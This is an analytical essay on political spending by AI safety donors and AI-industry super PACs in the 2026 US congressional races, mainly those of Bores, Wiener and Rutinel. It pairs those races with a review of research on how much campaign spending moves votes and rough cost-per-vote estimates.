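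Supporters started asking AI safety donors for money on the day Bores entered the race. They posted on forums popular with AI researchers and effective altruists, who try to give where each dollar does the most good. One supporter published a detailed estimate of what a gift would achieve. Another appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, came from someone who had given the legal maximum after reading an essay that called such gifts extremely cost-effective. By February, three quarters of the campaign's donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy AI safety advocates.

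Leading the Future had announced in November that it would try to stop Bores. He complained that its spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, according to Newsday. The network had spent $1.1 million against him by February 19, when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). A spokesperson for that arm told The New Republic that the opposing PACs wanted to end Bores's political career in retaliation for the RAISE Act.

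In March both networks shared polls that supported their own side, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported:

| Candidate | Public First's poll | Leading the Future's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% |

A poll for Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11 percent. Prediction markets favored Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, by a wide margin. Lasher won the June 23 primary with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Opinion may have changed a lot in three months, but donors who relied on either network's poll would have underestimated Lasher.

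Most of the money supporting Bores arrived late. Transformer's tracker showed $5.5 million for him and $4.17 million against him in early June. About a week before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, reported $10 million for him and $7.6 million against him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the final figures at about $19 million and $8 million. Roughly 70 percent of the support therefore came in the last three weeks, although the tracker may have been slow to pick up some filings. New York's early voting began ten days before the primary, so some of the advertising must have reached people who had already voted.

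Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, almost all of which must have gone to an outside group because of contribution limits. If each dollar spent attacking Bores canceled out a dollar spent supporting him, Bores had about $11 million in net support, roughly the same as Lasher had from Bloomberg.

### What outside groups spent for Bores

Published figures for the Bores race vary partly because reporters counted on different dates and included different groups. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gives more than $15 million as of the day before the primary for spending on both sides by groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sledge's $21.3 million also covers both sides but includes only Leading the Future and Public First.

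Estimates of the support from all groups are closer together. Politico reported more than $18 million, about $1 million less than Rogelberg. Adding up the individual groups gives a similar result:

- Public First's super PACs: about $15 million
- You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen: $1.9 million by early June
- Dream NYC: about $1.7 million
- Guardrails Alliance: nearly $300,000

The total is just under $19 million, of which Public First's share is the least certain part. Politico put that share at roughly $12 million just after the primary, and subtracting Leading the Future's $8.2 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million. Late or amended filings might explain the difference. If one of these lower figures is right, the total would be $16 million or $17 million, unless Larsen's group spent more in June.

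Anthropic's own gifts could not fund this spending, although some headlines attributed it to the company. Its employees funded some of it. Daniel Ziegler's gifts to Dream NYC had reached $790,000 by June, according to Mission Local, and an OpenAI employee gave the group another $200,000.

### What Lasher has said about AI

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported. Bores did not support one. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg reports that Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

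Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as a strategist, said it was reasonable to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. He thought Lasher might harm the industry more because of the moratorium.

Safety donors who gave to Bores were therefore paying for a chance to elect the person who wrote an AI safety law instead of a co-sponsor. That is worth less than replacing an opponent of regulation, but it could still be worth a lot, because Bores had made AI central to his campaign and would probably have spent more time on it in Congress than Lasher will. Lasher supports a moratorium on data centers, but that is a different policy from safety testing and doesn't show how hard he would work on catastrophic risks.

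### Scott Wiener in California

Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to make safety disclosures and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers.

Wiener announced his campaign on October 22, 2025, two days after Bores. The seat belonged to Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who had not said whether she would retire. One appeal to AI safety donors recommended giving to Bores first and then to Wiener, using a special link so that Wiener would know the money came from people who cared about AI safety. Pelosi announced her retirement on November 6, which greatly improved Wiener's chances. People who gave on the first day had taken a bigger risk, but they also helped him show early strength.

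Before the June primary, CalMatters listed these totals for the leading candidates:

| Candidate | Raised |
|---|---|
| Saikat Chakrabarti | $5.18 million |
| Scott Wiener | $3.43 million |
| Marie Hurabiell | $398,000 |
| Connie Chan | $389,000 |

Chakrabarti, a wealthy former technology worker, had planned to pay for most of his own campaign. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party. Wiener and Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi endorsed, advanced to the November election. Chan had raised less than a tenth as much as Chakrabarti.

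Wiener also had help from super PACs. Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener's super PAC is a dark-money mess* reports that one of them, Families for an Affordable SF, had raised more than half a million dollars and spent more than $260,000 on him by the end of March. It planned canvassing together with his campaign. The FEC has allowed this since 2024, when it decided that the coordination rules described earlier, which apply to advertising and other public communications, don't cover knocking on doors. The two organizations also paid some of the same people. According to 48 Hills, the super PAC paid more than $62,000 to a consultant whose Facebook page listed her as the campaign's organizing director.

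This exception weakens one of the arguments for hard money. A super PAC can now raise unlimited sums for canvassing and still work from the campaign's plan. Hard money keeps its other advantages, including the lower advertising rates.

Public First's nonprofit supported Wiener indirectly by giving $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a super PAC that backed him, according to Transformer's tracker. The tracker leaves this gift out of its total for the race, and Abundant Future may not have spent all of it on Wiener. The gift was about as large as everything his campaign had raised by the end of March.

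Wiener led Chan by 57 percent to 43 percent in the first results on November 3 (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*). Chan conceded the next day (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Wiener had represented San Francisco for years and had far more money than Chan before the primary, so he would probably have won without AI safety donors.

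Wiener's campaign presented him as the legislator who would bring "common sense" AI safeguards to Congress. In December he called for "very strong action" on AI when the new Congress meets (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He has worked on many other subjects, especially housing, and as a new House member he will have to choose among them.

### Manny Rutinel in Colorado

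Rutinel, then a state representative, sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state later replaced with weaker rules. He also sponsored an unsuccessful bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that develop frontier AI. Effective altruists already knew of him through his work on farm animal welfare.

Unlike Bores, he began with a large base of small donors. The $1.1 million he raised in early 2025 came from more than 27,000 people, and the average gift was $32.

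His main opponent in the Democratic primary, Shannon Bird, had opposed the 2024 act because she thought it would stifle innovation. Groups tied to the technology industry spent $5.5 million on television ads that praised Rutinel or attacked Bird, according to Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026). Bird responded that the district "isn't for sale." Organizations that support women candidates and reproductive rights spent about $1.7 million to help her.

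The $5.5 million overstates what AI safety donors spent. It includes $1.3 million from Somos PAC, a Latino-led group. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy gave Somos PAC $2 million through a nonprofit, but their gift may have had little to do with AI safety. Two sums are easier to connect to the safety side:

- Larsen's You Can Push Back spent $976,940 supporting Rutinel, as Citation Needed reports.
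- Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that spent $1 million supporting Rutinel and $1 million against Bird.

Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* first revealed Public First Action's gift after the June 30 primary. Public First said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements. The ads Transformer found were mainly about immigration, drug costs and voting rights. About 40 percent of the district's residents are Latino, so an established Latino group may have been better at reaching voters than a new AI group. The Democrats' main House super PAC had been discouraging AI groups from spending in the race, which was also a reason to keep the gift quiet.

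Prediction markets had favored Rutinel, a Democrat, for the nomination since December 2025, although polls were mixed. He won the primary and then defeated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in November (Associated Press' *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026)). The local radio station KUNC called the win decisive (Doerfler's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026)). The safety donors probably had their best chance to affect AI policy in the primary, where the two candidates disagreed about regulation.

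### What AI company employees gave

Transformer analyzed FEC data and found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. They gave an average of more than $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors. Their median total was $6,500, so a few large donors raised the average. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000 by the same date, and many of the largest OpenAI donors seemed to work on AI safety.

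By June, according to Mission Local, 45 Anthropic employees had given to Bores and 34 to Wiener. Sixteen OpenAI employees had given to Bores and 17 to Wiener. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who gave to all three candidates, said he was partly worried that US law doesn't require AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government.

The table shows direct gifts from employees of large AI companies. The Anthropic figures come from an October copy of Transformer's tracker, and most of the others date from June.

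| Candidate | Anthropic employees | Employees of other large AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | $263,000 | About $199,000 |
| Scott Wiener | $202,199 | About $173,000 |
| Manny Rutinel | $191,863 | About $100,000 |

Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 and Wiener just over $110,000 by the end of March, so their gifts to Wiener grew faster after that. The October tracker lists only seven candidates, so its $780,000 in direct gifts to candidates can't be used to update the March total of $880,000.

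These gifts were a modest part of the campaigns' money. Wiener had raised about $3.5 million by the end of March, roughly 3 percent of it from Anthropic employees. With later gifts and those from OpenAI and Google employees, the total is about $375,000, or 11 percent of that $3.5 million. The true share must be lower because Wiener kept raising money after March.

In March, Ballotpedia's *Manny Rutinel* listed $2.1 million in reported contributions to Rutinel's campaign. By late June, employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given him $265,000, about 13 percent of the March figure. Their true share must be lower, since the campaign raised more money in between.

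The out-of-state share of Bores's donations is a better guide to how much he relied on AI safety donors than the roughly $462,000 he received from staff at the AI companies. He also received donations from people at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research (which studies how to control AI systems), and other AI safety organizations. Three quarters of his donations came from outside New York, though some of those donors surely had other reasons to support him.

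The October tracker lists $5.29 million in individual gifts from Anthropic employees. About 78 percent went to super PACs, 15 percent to candidates and 7 percent to AnthroPAC.

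## What campaign spending does to votes

Political scientists have been trying since the 1970s to measure how many votes campaign spending wins, and some of their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Researchers disagree mostly about how to separate the effect of the money from the effect of whatever led donors to give it.

### Why the bigger spender usually wins

The candidate who spent more won 87.71 percent of House races in 2020. *Money's Not Enough* (Maxwell 2022) quotes this figure from the Center for Responsive Politics and argues that it is weak evidence of how spending affects elections. Maxwell's publisher, the Institute for Free Speech, opposes limits on campaign money, but the argument is sound. Donors like to back winners, so a popular candidate raises more money and might well have won with less (reverse causation).

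Many of those races were never in doubt. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the candidates in a safe House seat spend about $500,000 between them, compared with more than $2.5 million in the closest races. If an incumbent with $400,000 beats a challenger with $100,000 in a district that always votes for the incumbent's party, the bigger spender has won, but the money probably had little effect on the result.

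Reverse causation can also make spending appear to reduce a candidate's votes when it doesn't. Jacobson (1990) reports in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* that House incumbents who spend more get fewer votes on average. This is because they raise and spend the most when they face a strong challenger, which is also when they tend to do badly.

### Challengers and incumbents

Jacobson tried to get around the problem by following the same voters through a campaign. In 1986 ABC News and the Washington Post interviewed voters in September and again in the two weeks before the election. Jacobson studied 3,808 of them, in 38 districts where a challenger faced an incumbent. If money only followed popularity, well-funded challengers would have started with more support than poorly funded ones but gained no more than they did afterward.

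Challengers who spent almost nothing lost about three percentage points between the two interviews, while those who spent $900,000 gained about nine. The incumbents' spending had no detectable effect. Jacobson's explanation is that voters already know their incumbent, while most challengers start out obscure and have to pay to become known.

The method doesn't completely remove reverse causation. A challenger with an appealing message might raise more money and also win over voters as they start paying attention, even if the money had no effect.

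*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) examined House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Comparing the contests removes the effect of anything that stayed the same, such as a candidate's charm or the district's politics. Levitt found that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect that earlier studies had reported, and that spending by either candidate had an extremely small effect. But rematches are unusual, and many voters have already heard of the challenger by the second contest, so spending may have less effect than it would for a newcomer.

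Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, found a different result for Senate races. An extra dollar of spending helped incumbents about as much as challengers, and in an average race the incumbent's spending advantage raised the incumbent's vote share by 6 percent. To estimate these effects, Gerber used candidate characteristics, such as personal wealth, that affect how much candidates can spend but should not directly affect how people vote. The results depend on that assumption, which is debatable for wealth because a rich candidate may also be better known.

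Erikson and Palfrey (1998), in *Campaign Spending and Incumbency*, also concluded that incumbents' spending matters in House races, though new spending helps long-serving members less. Jacobson's claim that incumbents get almost nothing for their money is therefore probably too strong. Most of the evidence fits the more modest claim that money helps most when spent on candidates voters don't know.

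Researchers also disagree about how quickly each extra dollar starts to buy fewer votes. In Jacobson's analysis of the 1978 House elections, doubling a challenger's spending added about 2.5 percentage points, whether it rose from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $500,000 to $1 million, so the second increase cost ten times as much for the same gain. In the 1986 survey, however, returns barely diminished. *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections* (2016) finds that money and votes followed nearly a straight line in House and Senate races from 1980 to 2014. The paper uses a statistical model to correct for reverse causation, which gives weaker protection than an experiment would.

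### Television ads at the edges of media markets

Campaigns buy television time by media market, a group of counties that receive the same local stations. Two neighboring counties can have similar voters but belong to different markets, so voters in one may see many more political ads for reasons unrelated to the county's politics. Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois are both rural and have about 22,000 people each. In the last 60 days of the 2008 presidential campaign, stations in Fayette's market, St. Louis, aired thousands of presidential ads, while stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than 20.

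*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared pairs of counties like these in the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. When the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares moved by about half a percentage point. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that the 2008 campaigns paid about $170 for each vote decision they changed.

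The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* describes a broader study of races from 2000 to 2018 by Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and a co-author. They used the same border method on more than 4,500 races, 3,859 of them for the House, and also analyzed all counties. The table shows what a candidate gained from airing 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months.

| Office | Gain in vote share |
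|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 percentage points |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points |

In the same study, 100 extra presidential ads seemed to add 0.158 points without controls for differences between counties. Comparing neighboring counties cut the estimate to 0.018 points. The first figure was misleading because campaigns had been advertising where they were already doing well.

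Ads have a larger effect in a race for treasurer because voters know so little about the candidates. In one set of surveys, nearly half of respondents couldn't say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were. Vavreck and Sides concluded that ads work mainly by changing what voters think of candidates. Spenkuch and Toniatti, who looked only at presidential races, concluded that ads mostly change which party's supporters turn out. Both could be right, since few people can still be persuaded about a presidential candidate by November.

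### Experiments with mail, calls and canvassing

In a field experiment, researchers choose at random which voters a campaign contacts, so the results can't reflect donors giving more to popular candidates. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such experiments and similar studies with nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections is zero.

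Contact within two months of a general election raised support by 0.13 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of −0.29 to 0.55 points. The best guess is that campaigns persuade one voter for every 800 they contact, though the top of the range would mean one in 175. Only two of the earlier studies found clear effects. In one the candidate knocked on doors in person, and in the other the campaign first surveyed voters individually to find the persuadable ones.

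Kalla and Broockman's own experiments mattered because earlier studies of personal contact were small and imprecise. They worked with a national canvassing organization in 2015 and 2016 and found that even doorstep conversations had no average effect on how people voted in general elections. Voters who had a party label to go by and had heard weeks of news coverage rarely changed their minds.

These results are mostly compatible with the television studies. The experiments included very little television, and their few television results are too imprecise to rule out a shift of half a point. A shift that small is hard to detect in an experiment with a few thousand voters, though it could decide a close race.

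The experiments also measured persuasion, not turnout. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite estimates that getting one more supporter to vote costs $100 to $200 with mail and commercial phone banks, and $30 to $50 with volunteers and door-to-door canvassers. Canvassing is hard to expand because a campaign eventually runs out of volunteers and of supporters who might stay home.

### Primaries and little-known candidates

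All the candidates in a party primary belong to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose between them. Voters also tend to know less about the candidates than they do in a general election. Both facts suggest that advertising should affect votes more in a primary, and Kalla and Broockman predicted that it would.

The direct evidence is thin. Kalla and Broockman combined only seven estimates from experiments in primary elections. The average effect was 4.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of −1.4 to 10.4. They call the effect clear and significant, which is hard to reconcile with a range that includes zero. A few very small studies with huge results also pulled up the average. In one, a visit from the candidate appeared to raise support by 42 points.

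The most precise result is more believable. In an experiment by Gerber, mail from an incumbent raised the incumbent's vote share in a primary by 1.4 points (plausible range 0.6 to 2.2). J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* reports a 2.7 percent gain in the margin, apparently from the same experiment. The two figures roughly agree, because the margin moves about twice as much as the vote share. Incumbents' mail had no effect in the general elections Gerber tested.

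Ballot measures, which also lack party labels, provide indirect support. The average effect of contact across 23 estimates is 3.2 points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 5.0. Kalla and Broockman also report that their canvassing partner had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary.

Early contact works for a similar reason, since voters have heard little else about the race. But the effect doesn't last. In a 2006 experiment in Texas, researchers randomly chose when each of 18 media markets would see a candidate's television ads. The ads initially raised the candidate's support by about five points, but almost all of that gain was gone within two weeks. An experiment with early mail found a three-point gain, which had also disappeared when researchers measured again.

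### Early fundraising

A campaign can use early money to hire staff, raise more money and show that it is serious, instead of buying early ads. EMILY's List, which supports Democratic women who favor abortion rights, takes its name from the slogan "Early Money Is Like Yeast", meaning that early donations help bring in more.

For *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success*, Bonica (2016) collected the backgrounds of all 5,005 candidates who ran for Congress from 2010 to 2014. The candidate who raised the most money won 79 percent of contested House primaries. Predictions based on traits such as education, occupation and previous office were right only 58 percent of the time.

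That comparison shows that fundraising predicts victories well, not that it causes them. Donors can see things that don't appear on a résumé, such as whether a candidate gives a good speech. Reverse causation is therefore as much of a problem here as in general elections.

There is better evidence that other people react to early fundraising totals. Bonica notes that in the 2006 campaign, the Democrats' House campaign committee judged candidates almost entirely by how much they had raised and shut out those who had raised too little. The political scientist Danielle Thomsen has studied more than four decades of fundraising. In *The Money Signal* (2026), a UC Irvine interview about her book of the same name, she describes noticing that state legislators, usually strong candidates, were quitting House races before the primary. She told the Niskanen Center, in *How the Money Chase Governs Our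 Elections*, that a campaign's first fundraising report is critical because it sets expectations for what follows.

Early gifts from outside the district may also have become more useful. *No Experience Required* found that from 2016 to 2020, political newcomers who raised more early money from outside their districts were more likely to win their primaries and raised more later. In previous elections, early money from inside the district was the better predictor. This is encouraging for AI safety donors, who mostly live outside the districts they give to. However, the finding covers newcomers, and Bores, Wiener and Rutinel had all held office.

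### Attack ads from outside groups

Most of these studies provide little evidence about super PACs. Jacobson, Levitt and Gerber's Senate study measured spending by the candidates themselves. The two television studies also included ads from outside groups, and counted an attack on one candidate as support for the opponent. Spenkuch and Toniatti got similar results when they left out ads by PACs and super PACs, so there is no sign those ads worked much better or worse than others.

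Neither television study can show whether attacks win more votes than praise. Kalla and Broockman cite an earlier review that found no good evidence that negative campaigns win votes for the side that runs them.

None of these studies isolates the effect of attacks by outside groups in a House primary, such as those Leading the Future paid for against Bores. The two television studies cover only general elections, where voters whom an attack turns away from one major candidate will usually either switch to the other or not vote. In a crowded primary, they may switch to a third candidate, so a group that attacks the front-runner could help elect someone it likes even less.

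### Dollars per extra vote

A rough price per vote for a contested House general election can start from the television results:

1. Airing 100 more ads than the opponent adds about 0.085 percentage points.
2. If 300,000 people vote, that is about 255 votes.
3. Political ads cost an average of about $650 per airing in 2015 and 2016, or roughly $900 after inflation, so 100 ads cost $90,000.
4. Dividing $90,000 by 255 gives about $350 per vote.

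In a big city, each airing of an ad costs more and most viewers live in other districts. Super PACs also pay higher rates than candidates. If either factor triples the cost per vote, it rises to about $1,050. It could be much higher in New York or Los Angeles.

Persuasive mail looks worse. Suppose a campaign spends $3 per voter, enough for a few pieces of mail. If it persuades one voter in 800, each vote costs $2,400. At the optimistic rate of one in 175, each vote costs $525. If the true effect is zero, the campaign gains no votes.

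The older studies suggest that the range of $350 to $1,050 per vote is plausible. Jacobson's best-funded challengers did about 12 points better than those who spent almost nothing. They spent $900,000, or about $2.7 million in today's money, and 12 points of 300,000 votes is 36,000 votes, so each vote cost about $75. That is probably too low, because some reverse causation remains. If the true effect were only a tenth as large, in line with Levitt's finding about earlier studies, each vote would cost $750.

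For a primary, the best starting point is Gerber's mail experiment:

1. The campaign again spends $3 on each person on its mailing list.
2. Turnout is lower in primaries. If half of the people on the list vote, the campaign spends $6 per actual voter.
3. A gain of 1.4 points is one extra vote for every 71 voters, so each extra vote costs about $430.
4. Using the plausible range for the effect, 0.6 to 2.2 points, gives a cost of about $275 to $970.

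The estimate for television is similar if an ad works about as well in a primary as in a race for state attorney general. In a primary with 90,000 voters, 100 ads costing $90,000 would add 0.26 points, or about 234 votes at $385 each. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured television ads in primaries.

| | House general election | Crowded House primary |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed number of voters | 300,000 | 90,000 |
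| Cost per extra vote | $350 to $1,050 | $275 to $970 |
| Votes in one percentage point | 3,000 | 900 |
| Cost of one percentage point | $1.05 million to $3.15 million | $250,000 to $870,000 |

A vote costs about the same in both kinds of race, but a primary has far fewer voters, so the same money shifts the result more. The table somewhat overstates this advantage. In a two-person race, winning over one of the opponent's supporters changes the margin by two votes. In a crowded primary, the new supporter may come from a candidate who had no chance of winning, which changes the margin over the main rival by only one vote.

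The prices also apply only to modest amounts of additional spending. At $430 per vote, the roughly $19 million that outside groups spent to support Bores would have won him 44,000 votes, nearly half of all the votes in a primary of this size. That is not believable, even allowing for the money on the other side. Vavreck and Sides found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising, but a House primary with tens of millions of dollars in spending surely reaches that level.

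### The size and timing of a gift

At these prices, a $3,500 gift to a primary campaign buys between 4 and 13 votes. It would rarely decide a race alone. A hundred such gifts might add one percentage point in a primary, or slightly less than half a point if the cost per vote is at the high end.

A gift of that size helps a little-known candidate most in the first weeks of a campaign. Bonica found that non-incumbent House candidates who were not lawyers raised an average of $44,012 from individuals in their first 90 days, or about $63,000 in today's money. One maximum gift of $3,500 is more than 5 percent of that. The same gift matters less to a candidate who is already raising money easily. For example, it is about 0.3 percent of what Rutinel raised in early 2025.

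The evidence on advertising favors giving early and spending late. A campaign can use some of its early donations to hire staff and save the rest for ads in the final weeks, when the ads' effect has less time to fade before election day. Donations made in the final weeks may come too late to reach people who vote early, as some of the late money for Bores must have.

A gift of $100,000 or more to a super PAC should change the most votes in a primary where voters know little about the candidates and few groups are advertising. Once both sides have spent millions of dollars, the donor should expect to pay far more than $1,000 per vote.

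## What the 2026 results show about AI money

At several hundred dollars per extra vote, AI groups could have changed the result in only a few close general-election races in 2026, but they have still cited the results as proof that their strategies work. On Election Day, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) predicted that the competing groups would "be quick to claim victories, explain away losses".

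### Results in the primaries

Most of the money went to primaries. The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on them, according to Sledge. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

Alex Bores's loss in the most expensive primary was a win for Leading the Future and a defeat for Public First. Both networks also spent smaller amounts on candidates who won. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout, who became the Republican nominee in North Carolina's 1st district. Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, who won the Republican nomination in Alabama's 2nd district, and $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won his primary.

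White's *Election results*, the fullest record of the primaries, counts AI and cryptocurrency industry super PACs together. In the primaries for 88 seats, these groups got the result they wanted in 80, failed in four and had mixed results in four. But 28 percent of the $133.8 million they spent was on the losing side, so they spent far more on the average loss than on the average win.

### Results in November

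The table shows how each group did in the general election, based on Gage's lists. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together campaigned against candidates, so they succeeded when those candidates lost.

| Group | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Darline Graham (R), Aaron Flint (R), Laurie Buckhout (R) |
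| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | None |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Guardrails Alliance, targets | Jon Husted (R), Aaron Flint (R), Jay Feely (R), Laurie Buckhout (R), Jimmy Gomez (D) | None |
| Tomorrow Together, targets | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan (all R) | None |

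Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where Senator Graham lost to Annie Andrews by 51.1 to 46.7 percent, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network's super PACs had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham.

The two networks supported opposite sides in Florida's 25th district. Public First spent $857,426 on Singer, more than three times the $259,574 that Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz, but Moskowitz won by about five points.

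Sources disagree on how many competitive races Leading the Future lost. Gage lists three, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls South Carolina the only competitive race the network entered. Buckhout's race is one of those in dispute. White records Leading the Future's spending on her only in the primary, which she won, so her defeat in November doesn't show that general-election advertising failed, though it still matters to a donor who wanted an ally in Congress. The same is true of Marques.

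Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have a combined record of 11 for 11, but both groups targeted Husted, so the record covers ten politicians.

### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

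A group with that mix of races would have a high win rate even if its money had no effect. If it won all 74 easy races and, by chance, half of the 18 competitive ones, it would win 83 of 92, or 90 percent. By White's count, Fairshake won 84.

The published results allow only a rough version of this split for the AI networks. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan, and it won those. Elsewhere it won one of four races on Gage's list. That win, in Moskowitz's district, may also have been easy, since the district is not among the 12 competitive races that White counted as decided by the next morning.

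Public First spent money in three of those 12 races, in either the primary or the general election. Its candidates won in Colorado and Nebraska and lost in Alabama. Three races are too few for a donor to judge how good the network is at winning elections.

White also reports that crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races. That total is of little use for judging AI groups, because more than $64 million of it was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

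### The Democratic wave

Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

The Democratic wave can explain almost every result in the table. Of the 21 people listed, 18 ran in a contest between a Democrat and a Republican, and the Democrat won every time. Someone who knew the candidates' parties, but nothing about the AI groups' spending, could have predicted all 18 results.

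The other three are Ricketts, Wiener and Gomez. Ricketts, helped by $13.5 million from Fairshake, beat an independent. Wiener and Gomez ran in California races without a Republican. Wiener was the favorite. Gomez, an incumbent Democrat, lost to a democratic socialist after Guardrails Alliance attacked him. His defeat is the best evidence in the table that the money may have mattered, though he might have lost to a challenger from the left anyway.

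Most of the sums were also too small to account for the margins of victory. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election. At $350 to $1,050 per vote, that comes to about 600 to 1,750 votes. She lost by 3.3 points, or roughly 10,000 votes if 300,000 people voted.

Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio's 2024 Senate race and claimed credit for his defeat. Brown won in 2026 even though crypto groups spent more than $64 million to keep him out of the Senate. He had a different opponent the second time, but the change in the national mood is the more obvious explanation for the different result. The comparison makes Fairshake's claim about 2024 look weaker.

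### The choice of targets

The groups' records depend heavily on which party they helped or attacked. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Groups that favor the industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. In a good year for Republicans, the industry's record would probably have looked much better with the same spending.

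Timing also helped Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which announced most of their targets in October, when polls already showed which incumbents were at risk of losing. Leading the Future had committed to some candidates during the primaries, before it was clear how bad the year would be for Republicans.

Public First's results are weak evidence that donors should give only to its Democratic arm, because the Republicans it backed lost along with most other Republicans in close races. We can't tell from one election whether the network is right that a lasting AI law will need votes from both parties.

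### Anger at data centers

Voters opposed data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

It is less clear that this anger decided many congressional elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed a new data center in their area, but most of them voted Republican anyway.

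Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that members of Congress who favored the industry were the most likely to lose. Its scorecard rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost (87 percent) as "AI boosters", but the article doesn't compare that with the share among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans.

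Graham is the most plausible case of AI money hurting the candidate it supported. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and ran advertisements saying she cared more about data centers than the cost of living. That attack was probably more convincing because she was the industry's biggest beneficiary. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's help.

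### What voters said about AI

Gage reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

Both can be true. Voters can call several issues major factors, and most of those issues may push them toward a candidate they already prefer. Polls that asked for a single issue gave very different results:

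- Before the election, 3 percent of voters in an NBC News poll named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).
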